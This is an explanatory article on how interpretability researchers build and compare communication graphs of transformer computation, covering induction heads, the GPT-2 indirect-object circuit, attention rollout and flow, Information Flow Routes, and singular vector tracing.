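# Communication graphs of transformer computation: how they are built, aggregated and compared across models

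## What a communication graph of a transformer is

A communication graph is a diagram of how a transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models, arrived at an answer. Its nodes are pieces of the text or parts of the network, and each directed edge runs from a node that supplied information to a node that used it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, draw such graphs to explain particular behaviours, and call the subgraph that carries out a behaviour a circuit. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) uses the name "communication graph" for a graph of the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Other groups call such graphs traces, maps or attribution graphs.

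Communication graphs can be compared across prompts or across models. Two graphs can differ because the underlying computations differ, or because the people who built them counted different things as nodes or used a different threshold for including an edge. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what the parts of a transformer do.

### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads move information from token to token, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads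 each. A final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at token *i*, on entry to a given layer, as

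x(i) = embedding of token i + embedding of position i + outputs at i of all components in earlier layers

The equation is exact. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later one cancels it, so a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. Communication graphs depend on this, because anything a component reads splits into contributions from identifiable upstream components.

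An attention head moves information from source tokens to a destination token. It computes a query at the destination and a key at every source token up to and including the destination. The product of a query and a key is an attention score, and softmax turns the scores at each destination into weights that sum to one. The head then computes a value from each source token, sums the values in proportion to their weights, passes the sum through an output matrix and adds the result to the destination's residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine where the head attends, and the values and output matrix determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment. If we run a model that has only attention layers, record every head's attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function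 of the input tokens.

The query and key matrices multiply into a single QK matrix, Ω, so that the score for destination *d* and source *s* is

score(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s)

Both x(d) and x(s) are sums over upstream components, so the score is also a sum, with one term for each pairing of a component that wrote at *d* with a component that wrote at *s*. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read, slightly complicates this decomposition. Franco and Crovella found that most upstream heads in GPT-2 small write at least something into the directions a given downstream head reads, so many of these terms are nonzero. A graph with an edge for every nonzero contribution would connect nearly all the components to each other, so every method needs a rule for which contributions to include.

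### A small graph drawn by hand

The standard small example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLP blocks. An induction head completes repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again, the head raises the logit of "Dursley". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on what it learned about which words usually go together.

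This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies a record of the preceding token into each token's stream. At "Dursley", the record is that "Mr" came just before. The induction head then matches its query, made from the second "Mr", against these records and so attends to "Dursley". Real tokenizers may split the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley", but if it is treated as one token, the graph has eight nodes and seven edges. The nodes are the embeddings of the first "Mr", of "Dursley" and of the second "Mr", the position embeddings at the first "Mr" and at "Dursley", the two heads, and the output.

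| From | To | Enters through | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position embedding at "Dursley" | Previous-token head at "Dursley" | Query | The head's own position |
| Position embedding at first "Mr" | Previous-token head at "Dursley" | Key | The position one step back |
| Embedding of first "Mr" | Previous-token head at "Dursley" | Value | The identity of the token, "Mr" |
| Previous-token head at "Dursley" | Induction head at second "Mr" | Key | The record that "Mr" came just before |
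| Embedding of second "Mr" | Induction head at second "Mr" | Query | The token to match, "Mr" |
| Embedding of "Dursley" | Induction head at second "Mr" | Value | The token to copy, "Dursley" |
| Induction head at second "Mr" | Output | Residual stream | A higher logit for "Dursley" |

Without the key edge between the two heads, the induction head has no record to match against and the mechanism fails. A picture of attention alone would show one head attending from "Dursley" back to the first "Mr" and another attending from the second "Mr" back to "Dursley", but it would not show that the later head depends on the earlier one. Elhage and colleagues use this case to warn against taking attention patterns at face value. The table omits a direct edge from the second "Mr" to the output, which carries whatever usually follows "Mr" in training text.

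### Ablation and patching

A graph like this is a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the model. In ablation, they overwrite a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and see how the answer changes. Patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter saves an internal value from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the effect concerns the landmark and not, say, the language of the sentence. Inserting a value from the altered prompt into a run on the original tests whether the original value was necessary for the answer. The reverse insertion tests whether it was sufficient to restore the answer. These tests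 can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, and if the job needs both, restoring one changes nothing. Path patching confines the change to chosen routes through the network, such as from one head to a later one, so it is the natural test of an edge.

Ablation supports the general claim about induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect on any of the models.

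The detailed graph did less well in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), which tested it in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers fed unrelated text into every path outside the hypothesised graph and measured how much the model's loss changed on each token. A score of 0% is as bad as treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means the loss is unchanged on every example. The minimal graph scored 28.2%, even though the previous-token head was allowed to read any earlier token, not just the last one. This graph has the main idea right but, at least in this model, misses most of the effect. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads, which partly re-encode the current token, raised the score to 48.6%, and letting the induction heads match on the last three tokens raised it to 55.2%.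 The researchers then noticed that head 5 in layer 1 (counting both from zero) also promotes words that have already appeared, whatever came before them. Accounting for this raised the score to 73.5%.

### What counts as a node, and what earns an edge

The graph above used heads at particular token positions as nodes, as does *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026). Other methods use tokens alone, whole heads regardless of position, or learned features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained network finds. Finer nodes show more detail but are harder to compare across prompts, since positions in a 14-token prompt do not correspond to the same-numbered positions in a 20-token one.

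The rules for edges differ more. The one that takes the least compute draws an edge wherever one token attends strongly to another. Other methods patch an edge and keep it if the answer changes. Franco and colleagues take a head's attention at one pair of tokens and keep the upstream contributions that account for it. Query-side contributions become destination edges, and key-side ones become source edges. Wang scores how well the directions one component writes align with the directions another reads, without running the model on any text.

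That last method also changes the scope of the graph. A graph can describe one prompt, many prompts combined, or the model's weights. A graph of the weights shows the channels the model could use, whether or not it uses them on a given text.

These rules give quite different graphs of the same computation in the Dursley example. If tokens are nodes and attention provides the edges, the graph has only three nodes and two edges. If edges show only what causes attention, both value edges disappear from the table. A graph built from the weights would still connect the previous-token head to the induction head, but the connection would be the same for a text in which nothing repeats. A difference between two graphs is therefore evidence about the model only if the same rules produced both.

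### The indirect object task

Most of the methods share a test case, which makes them easier to compare. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right name is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject, and its two occurrences are labelled S1 and S2. END is the last token, where the model has to predict the next one. If A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject, the names in the completed sentence follow the order ABBA. If the sentence opens with "When John and Mary" instead, the order is BABA and the answer is the same. Wang and colleagues filled 15 templates, in both orders, with random names, places and objects.

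They score the model by the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure for patching because it can also detect components that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the right name got the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model. Stricter scoring may explain the gap, because the right name can be more likely than the other name but less likely than some third word, and its average probability in the 2022 experiments was only 49%.

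Wang and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, working backwards from the output and replacing activations with those from sentences that contained three unrelated names. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven roles.

| Role | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
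|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | (0,1), (0,10), (3,0) | S2 | S1 | Marks the name as a repeat and records where it stood |
| Previous-token | (2,2), (4,11) | Token after S1 | S1 | Copies a record of S1 one token forward |
| Induction | (5,5), (5,8), (5,9), (6,9) | S2 | Token after S1 | Marks the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | (7,3), (7,9), (8,6), (8,10) | END | S2 | Turns the name-movers' queries away from the subject |
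| Name-mover | (9,6), (9,9), (10,0) | END | IO | Copies the attended name to the output |
| Negative name-mover | (10,7), (11,10) | END | IO | Lowers the logit of the attended name |
| Backup name-mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | END | Varies | Replaces the name-movers after their removal |

The duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and the S-inhibition heads carry that information to the end of the sentence. This steers the name-movers away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) point out in *Talking Heads* that the circuit contains all three ways for one head to feed another. Previous-token heads act on the keys of induction heads, duplicate-token heads on the values of S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads on the queries of name-movers.

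A single edge in this graph can carry more than one kind of information. Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences to separate a signal about which name to avoid from a signal about which position to avoid. Reversing the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. Replacing the name signal with a random one lowered it only to 2.45. A graph that records only which heads communicate would look the same in all these cases.

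The circuit is also less settled than its table of roles suggests. With every other head replaced by its average output, the 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference, 0.46 short of the full model. This test left the MLP blocks intact, and the model fails the task without the ones after the first layer. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came closer, within 0.1 of the full model. However, removing the three name-movers reduces GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensate, and the smaller circuit cannot reproduce this because it has no backup heads. The larger circuit also failed the hardest version of this removal test, in which a search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference.

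## Graphs of attention weights between tokens

The simplest communication graph has tokens as nodes and attention weights as edges. Each head computes a matrix of these weights, with a row for each destination token and a column for each source token, so one run of the model supplies all the edges. GPT-2 small computes 144 such matrices for every prompt, and turning them into a single graph requires combining the heads within each layer and then combining the layers.

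### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways of doing this in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They were concerned about the upper layers, where each token's vector already contains information from other tokens, so attending to the vector at "key" no longer means attending to the word "key". They trained a six-layer model with eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". Above the third layer, the model's attention weights were almost uniform.

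Attention rollout traces the weights back to the input. It first averages the heads of each layer into one matrix, W. It then mixes in the identity matrix, I, to represent the residual connection, through which every token keeps its own vector:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Finally, it multiplies the matrices of successive layers, with the latest layer on the left. Each entry of the result is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input token to a position in the top layer, where a path's weight is the product of its edge weights.

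The induction example gives a small case with three tokens, "Mr", "Dursley" and "Mr". Suppose that there are two layers with one head each, a previous-token head and then an induction head, and that the first has these (invented) weights:

| Destination token | Attention to "Mr", "Dursley", "Mr" in layer 1 | With the identity mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| First "Mr" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "Dursley" | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
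| Second "Mr" | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |

In layer 2 we need only the row for the second "Mr", where the model makes its prediction. If the induction head's weights there are (0.2, 0.8, 0), mixing in the identity gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The rollout is then

0.1 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0.4, 0.6) = (0.26, 0.44, 0.30)

Rollout correctly gives "Dursley" the largest share. It gives the first "Mr" 0.26, of which 0.16 comes through "Dursley". That 0.16 is misleading because rollout counts every path as if content travelled its full length, whereas the previous-token head's output affects the induction head's key and need not travel any further.

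Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of an edge. A standard maximum-flow algorithm computes how much could flow between the top position and each input token, where each path is limited by its lowest-capacity edge. In the example, the maximum flows are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. They add up to more than one because the algorithm computes the flow for each input token separately.

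To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced input tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token, measured how much the probability of the correct class changed, and compared the resulting ranking of tokens with the ranking by attention. At the top layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement did not carry over to a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment, where they compared the rankings with input gradients instead and none of the three methods scored above 0.14.

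They also warned that their main model had no causal mask, so its tokens could attend in both directions. In a model like GPT-2, which attends only backwards, rollout favours the earliest tokens. As the table shows, this happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so weight that reaches it stays there and every further layer adds more. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a generative model. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own perturbation method. Attention flow required too much computation to run on large language models.

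Researchers still use rollout, but mostly make narrower claims about it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to image classifiers and notes that it gives the same map whichever class the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" to mean only what the rollout matrix encodes, not the exact evolution of the model's hidden states.

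### Attention Graphs in graph transformers

Ordinary text has no correct graph to compare an attention graph with. Graph transformers come closer to having one, because their tokens are the nodes of an input graph. For example, a model might classify scientific papers by topic, given a graph in which citations link the papers. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines whether attention in such models follows the input graph, and whether models of similar accuracy route information in the same way.

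They average the heads and multiply the layer matrices, as in rollout, but leave out the identity matrix, although their models have residual connections. Without the identity, the product in the "Dursley" example is (0.84, 0.16, 0), so the first "Mr" becomes the main source and the second "Mr" contributes nothing to its own vector. Averaging the heads has somewhat better support. In one-layer models with two heads, the heads' weights were always positively correlated, though the correlation was weakest in the models that could attend most freely.

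El and colleagues compared four variants of one architecture. Two restrict attention to a node's neighbours in the input graph, one with fixed weights and the other with learned weights. A third, distance-biased variant can attend to any node, but adds a bonus to the attention score equal to one divided by the number of steps between the two nodes. The fourth, unrestricted variant has no bonus and works like an ordinary transformer. All the models had one or two layers, with one or two heads per layer.

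The seven datasets differ in how often linked nodes belong to the same class. In Cora, a citation network, 81% of links join papers on the same topic, while in Texas, a set of university webpages, 11% join pages in the same category.

The main measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of recovered links that are real with the share of real links recovered. To compute it, the researchers kept only the strongest edges of each attention graph, about as many as the input graph has. The table gives the results for two layers and two heads. Its last column gives the expected score of a random graph with as many edges as the input graph, calculated from the size of each dataset.

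| Dataset | Accuracy, distance-biased | Accuracy, unrestricted | F1, distance-biased | F1, unrestricted | F1, random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 86% | 69% | 37.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Citeseer (papers) | 74% | 69% | 39.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chameleon (Wikipedia) | 63% | 50% | 34.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia) | 44% | 36% | 50.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Cornell (webpages) | 62% | 70% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
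| Texas (webpages) | 75% | 77% | 47.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Wisconsin (webpages) | 78% | 81% | 41.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The unrestricted models recovered almost nothing of the input graph, with F1 scores of at most 3.7% across all sizes, often no better than chance. The distance-biased models scored between 28% and 86%, partly because the bonus is designed to push attention towards neighbours. The unrestricted models' average attention to a non-neighbour was between 0.55 and 1.28 times their average attention to a neighbour, while for the distance-biased models the ratio was at most 0.03.

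El and colleagues conclude that, on datasets where linked nodes usually differ in class, the two variants reach similar accuracy by different algorithms. But the accuracies are similar only on the webpage datasets. On Chameleon and Squirrel, the distance-biased model leads by 13 and 8 points. The webpage test sets have only roughly 55 to 75 pages each, and accuracy varied between runs by several points, so a modest real difference would be easy to miss there.

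The graphs look different. Those of the distance-biased models have a strong diagonal, meaning that nodes attend mostly to themselves. El and colleagues infer that these models classify a node largely from its own features. However, the formula for the bonus doesn't specify the value for a node attending to itself, at distance zero, and a large value there would produce the same diagonal. The unrestricted models' graphs have vertical stripes, because nearly every node attends to the same few others. El and colleagues call these "reference nodes" and suggest that the model classifies each node by comparing it with them. This hypothesis is based on the shape of the graph, and testing it would require an intervention, such as removing the reference nodes (a later section covers such experiments).

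### What an attention weight leaves out

The stripes could also simply reflect attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention but contribute little information. Language models often have one such token, usually the first. Attention sinks are the clearest case of an old objection, which Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged, that attention weights don't measure how much information moves between tokens.

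Attention weights only scale the value vectors that a head adds up, so if a token's value vector is close to zero, even a large weight adds almost nothing to the head's output. If a head splits its attention equally between two tokens with opposite value vectors, the vectors cancel and the output is zero, yet the attention graph has two strong edges.

Averaging over heads loses still more information. In the indirect object circuit, the name-mover head (10,0) and the negative name-mover head (10,7) are in the same layer and both attend from the last token to "Mary", but they have opposite effects on the logit for "Mary". An average of their attention counts both as flow from "Mary" to the last token and hides this difference.

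Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much attention weights differ from tokens' contributions to the output. They define a token's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output's length, and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution. Excluding the first token raised this to 44.9%, and also including the cosine raised it to 83.4%.

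These percentages only compare attention with the researchers' own definition, so their removal experiments are stronger evidence. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked tokens by each measure and set the value vectors to zero in that order, leaving the sinks unchanged. Removing the tokens with the highest contributions worsened the models' text predictions more than removing those with the highest attention, while removing the tokens with the lowest contributions worsened them less than removing those with the lowest attention.

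Small value vectors can still matter. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero, predictions got steadily worse. These vectors point somewhat against those of the other tokens, and the researchers argue that they cancel the residue of many weak attention weights. Deleting every edge to a sink would therefore remove something the model uses.

The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes the reverse problem, where attention weights barely show a real connection. In its experiment, a small transformer learned to look up a bit at a given memory address. Flipping the addressed bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, and flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was clearly reading the right cell. For most addresses, however, the final position barely attended to that cell. Patching the residual stream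 showed that the bit's value moved towards the output over several layers.

Attention graphs can still be useful as data. *HalluZig* (2026) averages the heads in each layer, keeps the top percentile of weights as edges, and uses the shapes of the resulting graphs to detect hallucinations. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) computes spectral properties of attention graphs as signatures of valid mathematical reasoning. Such detectors need graphs that correlate with errors, which is possible even if the graphs don't correctly describe how the model reached its answer. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) requires more than correlation because it uses its graph to assign credit to individual tokens during reinforcement learning. It first reweights the attention so that flow is conserved on the way to the answer, which raw attention does not guarantee.

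### Information Flow Routes

If the trouble is that attention weights ignore what the heads move, one remedy is to weight each edge by the vector that travels along it. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, do this for the whole network. Their nodes are the states of each token's residual stream after every attention block and every MLP block. Each state is a sum of incoming vectors: the previous state, the MLP block's output, or a separate vector for every pairing of a head with a source token. For a state y and an incoming vector z, they define

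proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importance of an edge is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the edges into that state.

For example, the vectors (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0) add up to (2, 2). Their proximities to the sum are 1, 2 and 0, so their importances are one third, two thirds and zero. The longest vector, (3, 0), ranks second because it overshoots the sum and (−1, 0) cancels a third of it. The vector (−1, 0) gets zero importance, even though the sum would be different without it. Cunningham and Cirone's contributions can be negative, so they would at least reflect its effect.

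The tracing starts from the last token's final state. The algorithm keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03, then does the same for the states those edges come from, until it reaches the input. It needs only one run of the model and no altered prompt. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds on 50 indirect object prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated method based on patching.

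On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from the published circuit, along with several others that appeared for nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then traced sentences with three different names and compared how often each head appeared in the two sets. This comparison filtered out the extra heads, but it also filtered out the circuit's previous-token heads, which are just as active in the sentences with three different names. The routes therefore include any head that contributes to a prediction, even those the model uses for nearly any text.

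The same comparison exposed a weakness in patching, which is that the resulting graph depends on the altered prompt as well as on the model. In the "greater-than" task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to choose a later year. The original patching study used prompts ending in 01 as its contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that this hardly changed which heads were important, presumably because the model still has to choose a number above 01. With 00 as the contrast, the greater-than heads did become less important.

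The method works on any text, and in Llama 2-7B it identified some heads as important for addition but not subtraction, and others as important for code or for languages other than English. OPT-125m has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, and the two models had similar routes on both tasks.

However, the method takes the attention weights as given, so an edge shows what a head moved but not why the head attended there (a later section covers edges that show what causes attention). It also measures closeness to the next sum, which may have little to do with the answer.

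### Testing the routes by intervention

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the edges ranked highest by Information Flow Routes are the ones a model needs. They built circuits of increasing size from the top-ranked edges, replaced everything outside each circuit with values from an altered prompt, and measured how far the result fell from full faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes, so a score of 0 is perfect. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the routes scored 0.42, random edges 0.75, and patching each edge 0.02. On the same task, the routes did worse than random edges in Gemma-2 2B (0.75 against 0.69) and Llama-3.1 8B (0.83 against 0.74). They did much better on arithmetic in Llama, scoring 0.22 against 0.75 for random edges, and beat random edges in 8 of 11 combinations of task and model.

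Part of the shortfall may come from the set-up. Mueller and colleagues adapted the method to a graph of whole heads and MLP blocks, without token positions. Circuits score higher in their evaluation for capturing what distinguishes the original prompt from the altered one, but routes also include components needed for both prompts. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares languages, also found that routes tend to give larger and more generic circuits, and used them alongside path patching.

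In the most recent test, *Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026) traced two models that write music as text, ChatMusician with 7 billion parameters and MuPT with 190 million, as they predicted the chord that brings a folk tune back to its home key. Yu and Xia selected edges with an algorithm called Auto-Emergence instead of a threshold. It starts from the last position and adds the strongest available edge until every token has joined the graph. The resulting graphs contained 1.7% of all edges between tokens in ChatMusician and 5.3% in MuPT. Setting attention to zero on those edges overturned 83% of ChatMusician's correct predictions and 88% of MuPT's. In 96% of tunes for ChatMusician and 75% for MuPT, this did more damage than removing the same number of random edges.

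Removing random edges is a weak control, because most edges contribute very little. Yu and Xia also ran a more informative test, removing equal numbers of edges of different kinds. Edges between tokens outside the chord symbols made up 58% of the graph in ChatMusician and 68% in MuPT, and removing them did about as much harm as removing random edges. Removing edges within a single chord symbol did the most harm in both models. Edges from a chord symbol to other tokens made up 8% of the graph in ChatMusician and 5% in MuPT, but removing them had very different effects. It reduced the correct chord's lead over the highest-scoring alternative by 0.57 logits more than random removal did in ChatMusician, and by only 0.05 more in MuPT.

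## The name-completion graph of GPT-2, summed over 256 prompts

Information Flow Routes takes a head's attention as given and traces what the head moved. Franco and Crovella trace how that attention arises. An edge in their graph from an earlier head to a later one means that the earlier head helped make the later one attend where it did. They built the graph for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using 256 prompts of 14 to 20 tokens. The prompts come from the original 15 templates, in both name orders, with 106 different names.

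Franco and Crovella use a property of the QK matrix to separate the contributions that matter from the rest. This lets them trace each prompt in a single run of the model, without altered prompts.

### Splitting an attention score into 64 terms

Each head in GPT-2 small computes its queries and keys in 64 dimensions. Its QK matrix, Ω, has 768 rows and 768 columns, but it responds to only 64 independent directions on each side. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, finds a convenient set of these directions and writes the matrix as a sum of 64 terms:

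Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each u is a direction in the destination token's vector, and the v beside it is the matching direction in the source token's vector. The number σ, called a singular value, is the strength of the pair. All the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are all the v's. The attention score splits in the same way:

score(d, s) = sum over k of σₖ × (x(d) · uₖ) × (vₖ · x(s))

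A term is large only if the destination token has a large component along one direction of the pair and the source token has a large component along the other. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares the pairs to keys and locks. Franco and Crovella fold GPT-2's query and key biases into the matrix by appending a 1 to every token's vector.

The main finding is that a few of the 64 terms usually make up most of a score. In one example, the S-inhibition head (8,6) gave a pair of tokens a score of 28.1, which corresponded to 83% of its attention, and about six terms made up nearly all of that score. The number of terms that contribute substantially varies between heads in a way that fits their roles.

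| Head | Role | Directions in use when the head attends strongly |
|---|---|---|
| (4,11) | Previous-token | Mostly one |
| (8,6) | S-inhibition | About six, the same ones on most prompts |
| (9,9) | Name-mover | A larger set, with 12 that recur often |
| (3,0) | Duplicate-token | A broad spread |

Recognising the preceding token seems to take only one feature, but head (3,0) needs many directions because it must compare two tokens in every respect to recognise that they are identical. When these heads were not attending strongly to a token, their scores also depended on a small set of directions, but an entirely different set.

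Franco and Crovella define noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and count the remaining terms as signal. Suppose a score is the sum of 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The last four terms add up to −1, and including the 6 would make the sum positive, so those four are noise, and 9 and 6 are the signal. By this rule, the signal in GPT-2 usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. It also had few terms on 256 passages of unrelated text.

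However, the rule itself produces some of this sparsity. For example, given the terms 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, it keeps only the 3, even though none of them is an outlier. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a head responds to only a few features.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) later gave better evidence in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They studied Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size whose developers saved copies throughout training. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so they decomposed the difference between each score and the average score of the other tokens. They also measured sparsity with a formula that doesn't let terms cancel. In the heads that carry out the indirect object task, the decomposition became much sparser during training. This trend disappeared when they rotated the u's and v's at random and kept the singular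 values unchanged. The sparsity therefore depends on the particular directions, and a few large singular values can't explain it. Some of the largest terms even came from the smallest singular values.

The same researchers suggest an explanation: training lines up the singular directions with the features a head responds to. They tested this in a toy model where they could choose the features, training a single attention head to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the destination token and another in the source token. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two singular directions for that value matched the two features. When there were more pairs of features than the head had dimensions, the least important pairs shared a direction. Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2, so the match cannot be checked the same way there.

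### The parallel discovery in *Talking Heads*

Merullo and colleagues independently arrived at a similar picture, and Franco and Crovella learned of their work only after finishing their own. Unlike Franco and Crovella, who start from the directions that a later head reads, Merullo and colleagues mostly start from the directions that an earlier head writes. They apply singular value decomposition to the product of the earlier head's value and output matrices, which gives 64 components that each write along a single direction.

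They then measure how strongly each component connects to a later head with the composition score of Elhage and colleagues:

composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the matrix that writes, W₂ is the matrix that reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the first matrix writes along directions that the second reads. The score was too noisy to use for whole heads, and pairs known to interact often scored no higher than random pairs. It was much clearer for single components. One component of head (8,6) scored five standard deviations above the average component in its connection to the name-mover (9,9). The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. The duplicate-token head (3,0) had two, which feed the values of the S-inhibition heads. But Merullo and colleagues found no narrow channel between the previous-token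 head (4,11) and the induction head (5,5).

They tested the channels by editing the model's weights and measuring how much more attention (9,9) pays to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the dominant component from a single S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, though deleting it from (7,3) had little effect. When they deleted everything except the dominant component of each S-inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the component with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04, so here too the largest singular values were a poor guide to which components the model uses.

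Because a component writes along one line, a head's whole output can be replaced with a chosen point on that line. Moving the output of (8,10) one way made the name-mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second. The channel thus carries a name's position, whichever names the sentence contains, which fits the earlier patching results on the position signal. Swapping the contents of the S-inhibition channels between closely matched prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference, but it changed the model's prediction to the other name in only 35% of cases.

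A channel in the weights may also be unused on a given task. Of all the heads, (8,3) has the component with the strongest connection to (9,9), yet deleting that component changed the attention difference on the indirect object task by less than 0.01. The head seems to help find plausible continuations. It gave a noun about 35% of its attention when the noun was a likely object of the current verb (such as "pork" before "eating"), and about 5% when it was not. Merullo and colleagues picked the relevant components by hand for each case. To trace a whole graph automatically, Franco and Crovella select the directions separately for each prompt and pair of tokens.

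### Singular vector tracing

Franco and Crovella call their algorithm singular vector tracing. It starts from the three name-movers, (9,6), (9,9) and (10,0), and works backwards:

1. Check whether the head "fires", meaning that it puts more than 50% of its attention at a destination token on a single source token. Ignore the first token of the prompt, which is usually an attention sink.
2. Split the attention score into its 64 terms and discard the noise.
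3. Measure how much every head in the earlier layers wrote along the remaining directions, separately for the destination token and the source token.
4. For each of the two tokens, keep the smallest set of earlier heads whose contributions reach 70% of the total.
5. If a kept head itself fires from the token it wrote to, repeat the procedure from there.

If four earlier heads contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 to a token, the total is 10 and the threshold is 7. The first head's 5 falls short, but the first two together reach 8, so those two heads get edges.

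In step 3, the contribution of a head that adds the vector o to the destination token is

contribution = sum over the signal directions of √σₖ × (uₖ · o)

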